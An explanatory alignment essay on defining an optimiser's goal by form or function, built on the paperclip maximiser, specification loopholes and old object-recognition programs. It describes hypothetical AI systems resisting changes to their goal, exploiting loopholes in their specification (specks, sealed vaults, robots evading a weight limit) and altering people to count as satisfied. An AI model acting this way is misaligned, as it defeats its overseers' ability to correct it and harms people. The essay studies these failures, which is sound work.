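# Specifying an optimiser's goal by physical form or by function

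## Goals defined over a category of objects

An artificial system can be given the goal of making objects of a certain kind, for example as many paperclips as possible, more chairs or more diamond. Such a goal needs a quantity to increase and a test for which objects count towards it. People usually leave the test unstated when they order things from each other. A buyer and a supplier share a rough idea of what a paperclip is, and a supplier who exploited its vagueness would lose the customer. A machine given the same order needs the test in some form, whether its designers write it down or train it in, and what the machine makes depends on which objects pass.

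An *optimiser* is a system that searches possible actions or designs for the one that scores highest on its goal. If a weak optimiser only chooses among the six paperclips in a stationer's catalogue, almost any test for what counts as a paperclip will work. A strong optimiser chooses among all the arrangements of matter it can build, most of which resemble nothing its designers had in mind. Writing a test that still works across this wider range is a problem in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend.

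### The goal as a count

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, defines the standard example. A paperclip maximiser is an agent that always takes whichever action it expects to result in the most paperclips. Its *utility function*, the rule that gives each possible outcome a score, is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols, up to a constant factor:

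U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

Here n is the number of objects that ever pass the test for being a paperclip, and tᵢ is the number of seconds for which object i passes it. A thousand clips that each last an hour score 3.6 million, the same as one clip that lasts about 42 days. The agent is rarely certain of results, so it compares average scores weighted by probability. It therefore prefers an even chance of a thousand clips or none to a certain four hundred that last equally long. Yudkowsky requires only that when the agent has evaluated the consequences of two actions, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips, so it need not be all-knowing.

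The details about wire, paper and offices are all in the test, not the formula. The test is a *classifier*, a rule or trained model that determines whether an object belongs to a category, or how strongly. A commenter on the *Goal-concept identification* page of Arbital, an explanatory website that Yudkowsky co-founded, says that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or by degree, and that a utility function is the more general version of a concept.

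Two categories are now in play. The *intended category* is the set of objects that the designers would accept, on reflection, as what they wanted. The *specified category* is the set of objects that the written or learned definition actually accepts. They normally overlap without coinciding:

```
|<------- intended category ------->|
| false negatives | shared members  | false positives |
                  |<------ specified category ------->|
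```

A *false negative* is an object that belongs to the intended category but not the specified one, such as an excellent new kind of clip that the definition excludes. A *false positive* belongs to the specified category but not the intended one.

In *Goal-concept identification* (2016), Yudkowsky considers someone who wants to ask a machine for a real strawberry, not a plastic one. He sets aside whether the machine robs a passer-by to get it, what other side effects follow, and what philosophers might say about the word. He supposes that people have a good enough sense of what a strawberry is "so long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool it". That condition is difficult to meet because an optimiser searches for whatever passes the test, and it can find the same objects a forger would without intending to deceive anyone.

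A goal can also go wrong by leaving things out, even if its terms are well defined. *AI Alignment*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of a 2016 Stanford talk by its co-founder Yudkowsky, describes a robot whose utility is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. This goal picks out the outcome the owner wants as long as the robot can only leave the cauldron full or empty. If the robot can also keep pouring in water, the goal is inadequate because it includes no penalty for flooding the workshop, even though it defines "full" correctly. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser with a flawless test for paperclips could still use up everything else that people value.

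### Two ways to state the test

A *definition by form* describes an object's shape, size, material or arrangement of parts. A *definition by function* describes what the object does or can do, whatever it consists of. For the paperclip, one sentence of each kind might read:

- By form: a paperclip is a single length of round steel, bent three times in one plane so that one loop lies inside another.
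- By function: a paperclip is a thing for holding a few loose sheets of paper together.

An ordinary steel clip from a desk drawer passes both tests, and a coffee cup fails both. On four other objects the definitions disagree.

| Object | By form | By function |
|---|---|---|
| A clip that someone has pulled straight | No: the loops are gone | Yes: it is still a thing for holding paper, though out of order |
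| A staple | No: it has the wrong shape | Yes |
| A five-metre steel sculpture of a clip | Yes | No: it is for looking at |
| A plastic clamp | No: it is not steel | Yes |

The straightened clip passes the functional test only if "for" refers to a *selected function*, which is what an object is for, given the history of design, use or selection that explains why it exists. If the designers meant a *capacity function*, which is what an object can do in given conditions, the bare wire as it lies on the desk fails, and the two definitions agree about it. A classifier has to use one of these readings, even though English speakers can shift between them.

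Most designers would presumably reject the sculpture and the staple, which would make the sculpture a false positive of the definition by form and the staple a false positive of the definition by function. The plastic clamp is less clear. Someone who wants tidy papers would accept it, but someone filling an order for steel clips would reject it, so whether its exclusion counts as a false negative depends on what the designers wanted. A size limit would exclude the sculpture, and adding the words "without piercing them" would exclude the staple. However, the optimiser's search also covers objects that nobody has noticed, which these repairs may not exclude.

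### Where the paperclip example comes from

The paperclip example has circulated in two versions, which make different points. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2003) uses it to argue that a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal could be something completely arbitrary, such as manufacturing as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he attributes this goal to a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system. As a result, the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

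Bostrom does not say what the mistake was. But the passage ends with a warning, "We need to be careful about what we wish for from a superintelligence", and popular retellings have turned the mistake into a wish. The LessWrong post *the flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment* criticises a version in which a man called John asks an AI called Mary for as many paperclips as she can get. Mary drains his bank account to buy them, opens factories, and finally converts the Eiffel Tower, the world and the stars into paperclips.

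According to a historical note in LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the example to be about an AI explicitly instructed to make paperclips. Yudkowsky has since stated that he intended a different lesson: humans give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes converge on one that looks completely arbitrary from a human perspective. The AI ends up making tiny molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips. By April 2023, the entry's editors had renamed these shapes "squiggles" so that readers would stop picturing an AI that had been told to make paperclips.

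This account of the original intention comes largely from long afterwards. The LessWrong user No77e wrote *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?* (2023) in response to a Twitter exchange of October 2022 in which Yudkowsky called the common reading a misunderstanding. One puzzled commenter asked why the complaint had not come a decade sooner. Successive edits to the LessWrong entry have also changed the credit for the example's first appearance, from Bostrom's paper to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around 2003, and then to Yudkowsky's posts on the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for futurists. A reply to No77e cites a message on that list dated 11 March 2003. The difference in content matters much more to the question of definition than who came first.

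Alignment researchers call the two failures *outer misalignment* and *inner misalignment*. In outer misalignment, the designers give the system the wrong goal, as when John fails to ask for what he meant. In inner misalignment, the system ends up with a goal other than the one it was given, as when John asks for a holiday in Bali and Mary makes paperclips anyway. The version with an order for paperclips involves a problem of definition, because somebody has to say what a paperclip is and the system acts on the answer. The squiggle version involves a problem with what training instils. No one in that story defined a paperclip, and a better definition would not have helped, because the system was never pursuing a goal its designers had defined. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still think this second danger is likelier. In *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page of the online companion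 to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they expect an AI to end up with strange preferences that differ at least slightly from anything people meant it to have.

Even if training produced a system that faithfully pursued whatever test its designers supplied, though, they would still need to supply a test worth pursuing. The problem of definition is easiest to see if we assume such a system exists. One reply to No77e defends the older reading on roughly these grounds. If an AI is going to do exactly what people say, they have to say it extremely precisely, or the AI will "Goodhart" the goal, which means pushing a measure so hard that it no longer tracks what it was meant to measure.

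Another reply is that nobody will ever build a paperclip maximiser, so people who see through the story may wrongly dismiss the whole subject. On this view, a foolish choice of goal would more probably be something like "happiness". That is a fair forecast, but happiness also needs a test, and one that is harder to write. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk includes a system that optimises for smiles. At first it can produce them only by making people happy, but with more options it may fill galaxies with molecular smiley faces, each of which counts for as much as a smile on a human face. A commenter on Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* similarly says that people who predict a "paperclip maximiser" often mean any system whose goal is far enough from human preferences to leave a world just as worthless. The literal paperclip remains a useful example because everyone knows what one is, and it is still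 hard to define.

### Why the two kinds of error have unequal costs

The utility function makes false positives and false negatives behave very differently under optimisation, although they look symmetric in the diagram.

Suppose the optimiser has one tonne of material and all its products last equally long. If one object of a given design uses c grams, a tonne yields 1,000,000 / c objects. The score is a plain sum with no bonus for variety, so the best plan is to put all the material into the accepted design with the smallest c.

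Suppose the designers would be happy with any of a thousand designs, the lightest of which weighs 0.8 grams, but a clumsy definition produces false negatives by excluding nine hundred of them, including the lightest. If the lightest remaining design weighs one gram, the designers get a million good paperclips instead of 1.25 million. They lose a fifth of the output and some choice of style.

A definition might instead accept all thousand designs but also, by mistake, a clip-shaped speck that weighs a thousandth of a gram and could not hold a sheet of tissue. The best plan under this definition is to make a billion specks and no paperclips. The result is worthless, even though this definition misclassifies only one design and the clumsy one misclassified nine hundred.

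The outcome therefore depends on whether the designers wanted the acceptable object that takes the fewest resources to make, and has little to do with how many mistakes the definition contains. The five-metre sculpture looks like a glaring mistake in the table, but it would do no harm here, because an optimiser that can score the same point with a gram of wire has no reason to build it. The missing size limit that admits the sculpture also admits the speck, which would make up the optimiser's entire output.

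Designers who order from an ordinary supplier can look at the first batch and correct the order. Bostrom's superintelligence, however, would resist with all its might any attempt to alter its goal, because, as Yudkowsky explains, changing to another goal would lead to fewer paperclips as the present goal counts them. Even if the designers meant something else, their intention has no bearing on such a system's score. Bostrom suggests having the superintelligence help work out the real intention behind a request, instead of relying on a detailed definition. That could spare designers much of the wording, but only if the system's goal already gives weight to their intentions.

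The asymmetry between false positives and false negatives has limits. False negatives are as damaging as false positives if the definition excludes every acceptable design the optimiser can build. The asymmetry also depends on excluded objects losing nothing by being left out, as when a good paperclip design is never built. A system told to protect people, using a definition of "person" that excludes some of them, would do its worst harm through its false negatives.

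## Defining the goal by physical form

A definition by form treats a paperclip as matter in a certain arrangement. Anyone with callipers, a balance and a way of analysing metal can apply it to an object without knowing who made the object, who will use it or what for. Two identical objects are always classified the same way, even if one came from a factory and the other from a sculptor's studio. A written standard for such a simple object can also be short. The US government's standard, the Federal Supply Service's *Clips, paper* (1956), took up a single page.

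Most false negatives would do little harm, which adds to the appeal of a physical definition. Designers could pick one reliable design, describe it closely and have the machine make copies. The obvious choice is the Gem, the familiar clip with one loop inside another. According to Scientific American's *The Paper Clip*, it appeared around 1892 and has lasted despite its shortcomings. A machine that copied the Gem would never invent a better clip, but it would make a great many adequate ones. Alignment writers like diamond as an example of a physical goal for much the same reason, since a repeating lattice of carbon atoms can be defined more precisely than a bent wire.

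### A recipe for a paperclip

In a LessWrong comment thread about how hard it is to specify a goal by physical form, one commenter argued that a machine needs only "a shape to copy", and that the description might take a hundred bytes, which is trivial compared with the optimiser itself. Another commenter asked, "A hundred bytes in what language?" They doubted that a machine would have ready-made terms for shape and composition, and thought that size, density and the ability to hold paper might matter too.

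The thread then produced an actual recipe, which starts with a wire 10 cm long and 1 mm thick, made of 99.8% iron and 0.2% carbon. Measuring along the wire from one end, the maker bends three stretches into half-circles: from 2 to 2.5 cm, from 2.75 to 3.25 cm and from 5.25 to 5.75 cm. All the bends turn the same way, and the wire spirals inward, with the starting end outside the third bend. Nine numbers specify nearly all of this, and they would fit in a hundred bytes for a machine that already had the concepts of wire, iron and bending.

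The wire's volume is π × 0.05² × 10, or about 0.079 cubic centimetres. Steel weighs about 7.85 grams per cubic centimetre, so a clip weighs about 0.62 grams and a tonne of steel makes about 1.6 million of them.

The bends are less straightforward. Each is 5 mm long, and a half-circle of radius r has length πr, so each has a radius of about 1.6 mm and measures 3.2 mm across. If the wire starts at the origin of a grid marked in millimetres and sets off along the horizontal axis, it takes this course:

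| Distance along the wire (mm) | Course of its centre line |
|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | Straight from (0, 0) to (20, 0) |
| 20 to 25 | Half-circle to (20, 3.2) |
| 25 to 27.5 | Straight back to (17.5, 3.2) |
| 27.5 to 32.5 | Half-circle to (17.5, 0) |
| 32.5 to 52.5 | Straight to (37.5, 0) |
| 52.5 to 57.5 | Half-circle to (37.5, 3.2) |
| 57.5 to 100 | Straight back to (−5, 3.2) |

The second bend brings the wire back onto the line of its first leg, 2.5 mm before that leg ends, so two stretches of steel would have to occupy the same space for the next 2.5 mm. The last leg later runs into the second one in the same way. A maker could lift the wire so that it passes over itself, but the result would be one turn of a coil with a constant width. The recipe requires an inward spiral, which equal half-circles that all turn the same way cannot form, so no object satisfies every clause.

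For the legs of a 1 mm wire to lie side by side, each bend must be at least 1 mm narrower than the one before, which makes it about 1.6 mm shorter along the wire. The straight stretches also need new lengths, because the third leg is 20 mm long and the second is only 2.5 mm, so the third would run through the first bend even with the narrower bends.

The commenter later reposted the recipe, mentioning that it had received some upvotes. Readers who know what a paperclip looks like probably pictured one and supplied the right proportions themselves. A machine that applied the clauses literally would give every possible object a score of zero, so no plan would rank above any other. If a programmer fixed this by deleting the spiral clause, the machine could make narrow hairpins about 4 cm long, each with a small coil partway along.

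Anyone can correct this slip by drawing the shape, and it hardly refutes definition by form. But correcting it requires knowing what the clip is for and what it normally looks like, and the recipe includes neither. Some shapes are also too complex to check by drawing them. *Algorithms for Manufacturing Paperclips and Sheet Metal Structures* (Arkin, Fekete and Mitchell, 2001) treats bending wire into a specified structure as a problem in computational geometry. It relates this problem to whether a jointed ruler that does not cross itself can always be straightened, a question that was open for several years before mathematicians showed that it can.

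Other participants in the thread objected to the project itself. One brought up staples, a one-pound paperclip figurine used as a paperweight, and a computer directory, which might have been called a "paperclip" if designers had chosen that metaphor over the folder. On this view, paperclips seem easy to define because few of the differences between candidates matter and people find it obvious which ones do, and both facts depend on human values. The commenter who proposed learning the category from examples, by clustering a large sample of manufactured clips, said that the aim had never been a complete definition. The proposal picks out a subset that people would still call paperclips, and it matters little that it excludes many others, a defence that also works for the recipe.

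For paperclips, that seems right. Human values influence the choice of clauses, but only when the designers write the definition, and the machine does not have to consult those values afterwards. The definition's success then depends on whether the clauses cover all the features the designers care about.

### Without a size clause

Suppose the designers correct the bends but treat size as incidental. They define a paperclip by its proportions, as steel wire a hundred times as long as it is thick, bent into the loops of a Gem clip. Mass falls with the cube of scale, so a clip a tenth the size in every dimension weighs a thousandth as much. A tonne of steel would make about 1.6 billion of these clips.

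Nothing in the goal stops the search there. An iron atom is about a quarter of a nanometre across, so a wire one atom thick is four million times thinner than the original. Shrinking the whole clip in proportion divides its mass by the cube of four million, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹, so the tonne now makes about 10²⁶ clips, each a bent chain of some hundred atoms. The alloy clause hardly limits this. Steel with 0.2% carbon by mass contains about one carbon atom in every 108, and a chain of 99 iron atoms and one carbon atom meets the requirement after rounding. Such a chain might not hold its shape, but if it could, it would meet the specification.

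Yudkowsky argued in a LessWrong discussion of squiggles that a very wide range of goals are best met by making large numbers of things, each "as small as it can be" while still counting towards the goal. He compared this with people buying cookies that cost a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, to have money left for more fun. Asked for odds, he guessed that one in four uncontrolled superintelligences would spend most of their resources on tiny squiggles. He had never considered the question before, and he thought the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

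His wider argument about the danger of AI does not depend on the squiggles being small. They could be giant mechanical clocks, or nickel shapes the size of a solar system, and be just as worthless. Size matters more to someone trying to define a paperclip, because it can determine whether an object is a paperclip in the intended sense.

A similar pressure could arise without a central optimiser. In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun imagines a population of clip-making machines that copy themselves, with no authority to enforce the goal. One machine might save material by making smaller clips. The machines that reproduced most effectively would come to dominate, and eventually they might make hardly any clips.

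The preference for small objects comes from counting paperclips, but designers could score their total mass instead. A tonne of steel would then score the same as 1.6 million desk clips or as a single clip bent from a bar 12 cm thick and 12 metres long. The optimiser would make whichever took the fewest resources per tonne. That might well be the single giant clip, because it needs only three bends. A counting goal gives no reason to build one that large.

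### Adding clauses

The natural way to rule out atomic clips is to set a minimum size. *Edge instantiation*, a page Yudkowsky wrote for Arbital that is now hosted on the Alignment Forum, explains why the optimiser may still not make ordinary clips. It draws on the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features to extreme values. Each clause added to the definition rules out one extreme, and the optimiser moves to another.

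If the designers restore the original outside dimensions, 10 cm by 1 mm, but don't require the wire to be solid, a tube with a wall one atom thick fits those dimensions and uses about a millionth as much steel as a solid wire. Specifying the alloy changes only the composition of the wall, in which one atom in 108 must now be carbon.

A stiffness test requires a more substantial object. But the metal near the surface of a rod provides most of its resistance to bending, so a tube with 29% of the steel can be half as stiff as solid wire of the same width. If the designers set the threshold at half the stiffness of solid wire, to allow for some variation, the optimiser makes every clip a tube that barely passes.

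| Clauses in force | Cheapest object that passes | Number per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Proportions and alloy | Chain of about 100 atoms | 10²⁶ |
| Outside dimensions added | Tube with a wall one atom thick | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| Stiffness added, at half that of solid wire | Tube with 29% of the steel | 5.5 million |
| Solid wire required | Clip of ordinary weight | 1.6 million |

The designers might next require each clip to last a hundred years. The optimiser could use thicker metal or a protective coating, but sealing the clips in a dry vault might take fewer resources. Handling wears clips out, so a vault that nobody can open would preserve them best.

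According to the Alignment Forum's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, this pattern occurs because an option's close neighbours usually share most of the features that made it rank highest. When designers forbid that option, the search settles on the most similar one that the ban does not cover. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the substitute may be just as dangerous as the original. In a version of Yudkowsky's cauldron example, the designers try to prevent the flood by forbidding the robot to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The robot stays within the limit by building other robots to move the rest. Businesses often respond to new laws in a similar way, replacing a profitable practice with one that barely complies with the letter of the law.

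This pattern occurs only when the system is searching for whatever meets some criterion, the options are too numerous and varied for its designers to know they have described all the relevant similar ones, and the system lacks a complete test for what the designers value. A rule against playing in the centre square at noughts and crosses works because a person can check all nine squares and confirm that no other square does the same job. By contrast, forbidding a system from giving people heroin to make them happy still leaves it countless other chemicals.

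Defining one particular clip is closer to noughts and crosses than defining clips in general is. In the table, four rounds of clauses turn an output of useless specks into something close to what the designers wanted. An engineer could also specify the shape of each bend, the surface finish and the heat treatment of the steel. The optimiser would still exploit the tolerances, but these can be narrow enough that the result doesn't matter. *A-A-2792A*, a US government purchasing specification for clips, sets three measurements of its smallest size at 9, 13 and 10 mm, each with a tolerance of 1 mm either way. An optimiser short of material would make every clip to the minimum measurements of 8, 12 and 9 mm, and few office workers would notice.

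*Edge instantiation* similarly allows that if what people valued were simple enough to specify in full, the highest-scoring plan would be the one they wanted. The case for defining a goal by physical form is therefore good when the goal is a small rigid object whose relevant features the designers can all list. It weakens as the category widens. The molecules covered by the word "poisonous", for example, vary so irregularly that nobody could define them with a few physical clauses.

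Designers can also limit the options available to the optimiser instead of lengthening the definition. Another LessWrong commenter described how a programmer would normally set up such a task. The program counts paperclips in a crude simulation of Newtonian mechanics, where wire is a basic object with fixed properties and comes off an endless spool. The optimiser looks for ways to bend the wire using as little electricity and expensive machinery as possible. It cannot propose hollow or atom-thick wire because the simulation contains neither. The simulation therefore replaces several clauses in the definition, but only if the system just plans inside it and people run the factory.

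### Physical limits on the size of a clip

The lifetime clause raises the question of whether tiny clips would win. A LessWrong essay, which its author later called a joke, argues that no size works. It defines a paperclip as wire of any material in the shape of Clippy, the Microsoft mascot, without the eyes. A clip one atom thick stops being a clip as soon as a single atom moves. A planet-sized clip would develop a molten core, and with more mass would begin nuclear fusion. Gravity would pull even a Moon-sized clip out of shape. The author guesses that the limit is around the size of Australia, and that clips that large would need to be light years apart to avoid colliding. Ordinary clips would eventually pile up into a planet or wear away under cosmic rays. The essay concludes that the thought experiment fails because nobody can maximise paperclips.

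Several commenters pointed out that maximising something means increasing it as far as possible, not without limit. If very small clips fall apart and very large ones collapse, those limits help determine the maximum, and if clips decay, the plan must include protecting them. This reply is correct, and the optimiser can weigh material against durability. A clip twice as large in every dimension uses eight times the material, so it is worth making only if it lasts more than eight times as long.

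By this measure, small clips can score well even if they are extremely fragile. Suppose that a desk clip would last 13.8 billion years, the present age of the universe. An atom-thick clip uses so little steel that it would score as well per gram if it held its shape for seven thousandths of a second. Larger clips could still score better, because the utility function that Yudkowsky describes counts seconds over the whole lifetime of the universe, and a sturdy clip might last far longer than the universe has so far. The best size depends on decay rates that the essay does not calculate.

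Another commenter thought the essay's puzzles about what counts as a paperclip were irrelevant, because an AI described as maximising paperclips already has some specific goal. It can pursue that goal without working out what the phrase means, just as an autopilot can fly a plane without working out what "optimal flight path" means. This is true of the finished machine, but its designers have to settle the meaning before they build it, because the code will implement some specific goal even if their English description is vague.

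Physics can determine which size of clip scores best, but the best-scoring clip need not be useful. A definition by form can specify a wire's length, alloy and curves without requiring it to grip paper, and it gives the clips in the sealed vault a full score. Designers can choose a shape because it works, but the definition tests only the shape. *A-A-2792A* specifies dimensions but also requires clips to feed through a dispenser without jamming and, in a separate test, to hold paper without letting it slip.

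## Defining the goal by function

Suppose the designers instead define a paperclip by its function. An object counts if it holds ten sheets of office paper together when someone picks them up by any one sheet. A chain of a hundred iron atoms fails this test, and so does a steel tube with a wall one atom thick. The designers don't need separate clauses for size, solidity and stiffness, because an object without enough of each will drop the paper.

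The same test accepts designs that nobody has thought of yet, including any that work better than the Gem. People also usually want an object for its function. *A General Framework for the Representation of Function and Affordance* (Ho, 2022) argues that people name an object's category mainly as shorthand for what it can do. Someone who hears "I see a glass" learns that there is something nearby to drink from.

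If that is right, the pressure to use less material, which ruined the loose physical definitions, could help the designers. The optimiser would look for the least material that still holds ten sheets, roughly as a good engineer would. This depends on the test accurately measuring how well the job is done.

### Deriving a shape from a purpose

Early attempts to define objects by function came from computer vision, the study of how programs can recognise things in images. In *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, Winston, Binford and colleagues (1982) thought it was too hard to describe an object's appearance to a vision system, and easier to describe its purpose. For example, one functional description covers all cups, whatever their shape. They therefore gave their program the function and had it work out the physical descriptions.

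Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out the cup problem step by step. A cup is anything liftable and stable that is also an open vessel. A camera cannot see liftability, so the program needs rules that connect each function to visible features:

- A light object with a handle is liftable.
- An object with a flat bottom is stable.
- An object with a hollow that points upwards is an open vessel.

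The program then takes a single example, a light cup belonging to someone called Edgar, and uses the rules to prove that it is a cup. The proof relies on the cup's lightness, handle, flat bottom and hollow, but not on its colour or owner. The program keeps only the features the proof used and replaces Edgar's cup with a variable. The result is a physical description under which any light object with a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow is a cup.

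Winston's own program, ANALOGY, had no general rules of this kind. It used a library of annotated examples, including a brick whose flat bottom made it stable and a suitcase whose handle made it liftable. Its method relied on the assumption that whatever held for the brick would hold for everything else. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, this gives a plausible explanation, not a proof. A flat bottom keeps a brick upright partly because bricks are squat, and a flat-bottomed pole two metres tall would fall over easily.

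The derived description is usually narrower than the function, because it covers only objects that work for the same reason as the example. A paper cup has no handle, so this description excludes it, though a false negative like this does little harm. False positives occur because the rules hold for most household objects but not for all possible ones. A light colander with a handle and a flat base satisfies all three rules, but it can't hold liquid.

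*PROLOG EBG*, a version of the example written in the programming language Prolog, adds two rules that classify an object as light if it is small or if it is made of feathers. A feather vessel with the right parts would pass as a cup, and so would a microscopic one, because "small" has no lower limit. The program also mistakenly records flatness as a property of the word "bottom" rather than of a particular object's bottom. Once it has learned that the example cup has a flat bottom, it will classify every object with a bottom as stable, including a round flask. This mistake is harmless in a lesson with only one cup, but a search over many objects could exploit it. Mitchell and colleagues avoid it by giving each object's bottom its own symbol.

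### A program that recognised chairs

Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, then at the University of South Florida, tested a functional definition on a larger scale. In 1991 they published a program that takes a computer drawing of an object's surfaces and decides whether the object is a chair. Bowyer writes in *Object Recognition Based on Functionality* that, to the pair's knowledge, it was the first working system to explore a purely functional definition of a category.

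The program stores no model of any chair. Instead, it has a list of functions for each type. A conventional chair must provide a surface to sit on and stable support, a straight-backed chair must also support the back, and an armchair must support the arms as well. Separate lists cover lounge chairs, highchairs and the Balans chair, on which the sitter half kneels. The program checks each function with some combination of five tests:

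- Relative orientation measures the angle between two surfaces. A seat should be roughly parallel to the ground, and an upright back roughly at right angles to the seat.
- Dimensions compares width, depth, area and height with ranges taken from ergonomic research.
- Stability checks that the object touches the ground at three or more points that are not in a line, with its centre of mass above the area they enclose. The program then applies a weight at various points on the seat and checks again.
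- Proximity checks that the parts are in the right places, such as a back that is close to the seat, above it and opposite the front.
- Clearance checks that nothing blocks the space for the sitter's torso and legs.

Each test returns zero if no part of the object falls within the permitted range. Otherwise, it returns a list of candidate parts, with scores of up to one. The program combines these into a score for the whole object, which must reach a threshold. If no part can perform a required function, the score may drop to zero, and the program tries the next type of chair.

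With an armchair, for example, the size test leaves three candidates for the seat: the seat itself, its underside and the chair's back. The program tips the chair to make each candidate level in turn. It rejects the back because nothing then supports it at the right height, and the underside because the upturned chair fails the stability test. It then looks for a back and a pair of arms in suitable positions around the real seat.

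Stark and Bowyer ran the program on 101 objects, which their designers had labelled by intuition as chairs or not.

| Designers' label | Program accepted | Program rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (38 objects) | 37 | 1 |
| Not a chair (63 objects) | 17 | 46 |

The program missed one chair because it could not find a continuous seat of the right size. By the designers' labels, it wrongly accepted 17 objects, nearly a third of everything it classified as a chair. One was a waste bin, which a person can turn over and sit on. Stark and Bowyer (1992), in *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition*, extended the program to furniture in general and ran it on more than 250 objects. The results again largely agreed with people's judgements, and the biggest disagreements again involved objects that people would not call furniture but could use as furniture in an unusual orientation.

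The bin is a good answer if the designers of the goal just want somewhere to sit, but a poor one if they want to furnish a dining room. Marvin Minsky, whose remarks on chairs partly inspired the program, thought that knowledge of function had to be combined with knowledge of structure.

Ho objects that the program's definitions are not really functional. The program describes ordinary chairs and Balans chairs separately, by their visible features, so it misses what they have in common. A definition based on how a person sits would cover both. It would also cover tables, stones and boxes, which Ho counts as an advantage because an intelligent system should be able to find something to sit on when there are no chairs. But someone who used this definition to order chairs from an optimiser would get more objects like the bin.

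A more serious problem with using the program as a goal is that it infers function from shape. It treats every object as uniformly dense, and the weight it places on the seat shifts the centre of mass but cannot break anything. A closed box 40 cm square and 45 cm high is about the size of a stool and should pass as a conventional chair. The box has a surface area of 1.04 square metres, so it would weigh about 16 grams if made of tissue paper weighing 15 grams per square metre. An optimiser could make about 64,000 of them from a tonne of paper, and each would collapse if someone sat on it. The program can also rescale an object to the size of a typical chair before testing it, and with that option on, the boxes could be microscopic.

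Having a machine press on each object could fix this. GRUFF-I (1998), a later system in Bowyer's list, plans physical interactions with the objects it examines. Pressing tests the function much more directly than looking at a drawing, though somebody still has to choose how hard and how long to press.

### Can hold, is for holding, is holding

The bin can seat a person, but it is not for sitting on, and most of the time nobody is sitting on it. In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) makes the same distinctions about pumping. A thing may be capable of pumping even though it never functions as a pump and pumping is not its function. The phrase "holds paper together" is ambiguous in the same way, and an optimiser would behave very differently depending on which meaning its designers programmed.

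Suppose the designers mean that the object *can* hold paper, which is a capacity function. Almost anything can hold paper under some conditions, so the designers have to choose a set of test conditions, C, and count an object only if it can hold paper in all of them. If C consists of holding two thin sheets together for five seconds, a drop of water might pass, because wet sheets cling. A drop weighs about 0.05 grams, so a tonne of water makes 20 million of these "paperclips", compared with 1.6 million from a tonne of steel wire. The optimiser would seal the drops in to stop them evaporating. It would not make any paper, because a drop that could hold paper counts even if it isn't holding any.

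Adding conditions to C, such as a month in a dry room, would rule out the water. It would also rule out some acceptable clips, such as one that rusts in a damp room if C includes damp. These false negatives usually do little harm, so designers should favour a demanding test, as long as something they would want can still pass it. But no list of conditions would get the clips out of the vault, because a sealed clip keeps its capacity and therefore its score.

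On Cummins's own, stricter account, a capacity is a function only if it helps to explain what some larger system can do. The heart functions as a pump because its pumping helps to explain how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and wastes. Cummins sees little point in explaining the circulatory system's noise by the heart's noise, since the part and the whole are doing nearly the same thing, though he concedes that the difference between the two explanations is a matter of degree. For paperclips, the larger system might be an office that keeps its documents in order. Clips in a vault contribute nothing to that, so an optimiser with this goal would have to build offices too, or whatever took the fewest resources to build and still met its definition of an office.

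Designers who want objects that are *for* holding paper need a selected function, which depends on history. Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, and the philosopher Ruth Millikan developed this account in a different form. *Function and Teleology*, a chapter in a companion to the philosophy of biology, uses the example of windscreen wipers, which manufacturers put on cars because they remove water. Buller gives a standard version for living things: a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, selection favoured the trait because it had produced that effect.

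Cummins objects that evolution does not supply this kind of explanation. Freshwater protozoans have a structure called the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water. Some marine protozoans have it too, although they have no excess water to expel. In his view, an organism has the structure because its genetic plan specifies it, and selection only determines which plans survive. The objection has less force for office supplies, because a manufacturer does make more of a clip when customers reorder it. In *Biofunctions*, Millikan treats both notions of function as apparently useful in biology and says that Cummins's aim was entirely different from hers. In another paper, she observes that many writers on the subject assume their task is to analyse how people use certain words. The designers of a goal can leave that question open, since they are free to choose either notion, but they need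 to know how a machine would act on the one they choose.

Suppose an object counts as a paperclip if it is a copy of something that was selected for holding paper. The optimiser can make two prototypes, keep the one that grips and copy it a billion times, so the selection takes almost no effort. The copies do not have to grip, because a thing can have a function that it cannot perform. Cummins allows that people may properly say this of a device whose designers intended it to prevent accidents. This feature of selected functions let the straightened clip count as a paperclip, and it would also let a billion copies made with too little steel count. To exclude them, the optimiser's designers would have to say how much a copy may differ from the original, which is a question about form. They would also need a way to check an object's history. Two identical pieces of wire can have different histories,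 so the machine would have to rely on records, and false records may be easier to produce than clips.

If an object counts only while it is holding paper, the vault is useless without paper, so the optimiser has to make paper as well as clips. An A4 sheet of ordinary office paper weighs about 5 grams and a steel clip 0.62 grams, so a clip on two sheets needs 16 times as much paper as steel. The optimiser would save paper by cutting it into the smallest scraps that still count as sheets, or by crowding as many clips as possible around the edges of the same two sheets. The designers would then have to define "sheet". They would also find it hard to read anything, because taking off a clip stops it from counting.

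They might try to prevent this by counting only clips whose users are satisfied. Satisfied users then become an input to production, like steel. If they are in short supply, the optimiser has a reason to produce more people, persuade existing people to accept worse clips, or alter them so that any clip will please them. The satisfied user that is easiest to produce might not be a person, just as the easiest smile to produce in Yudkowsky's Stanford talk was not on a human face.

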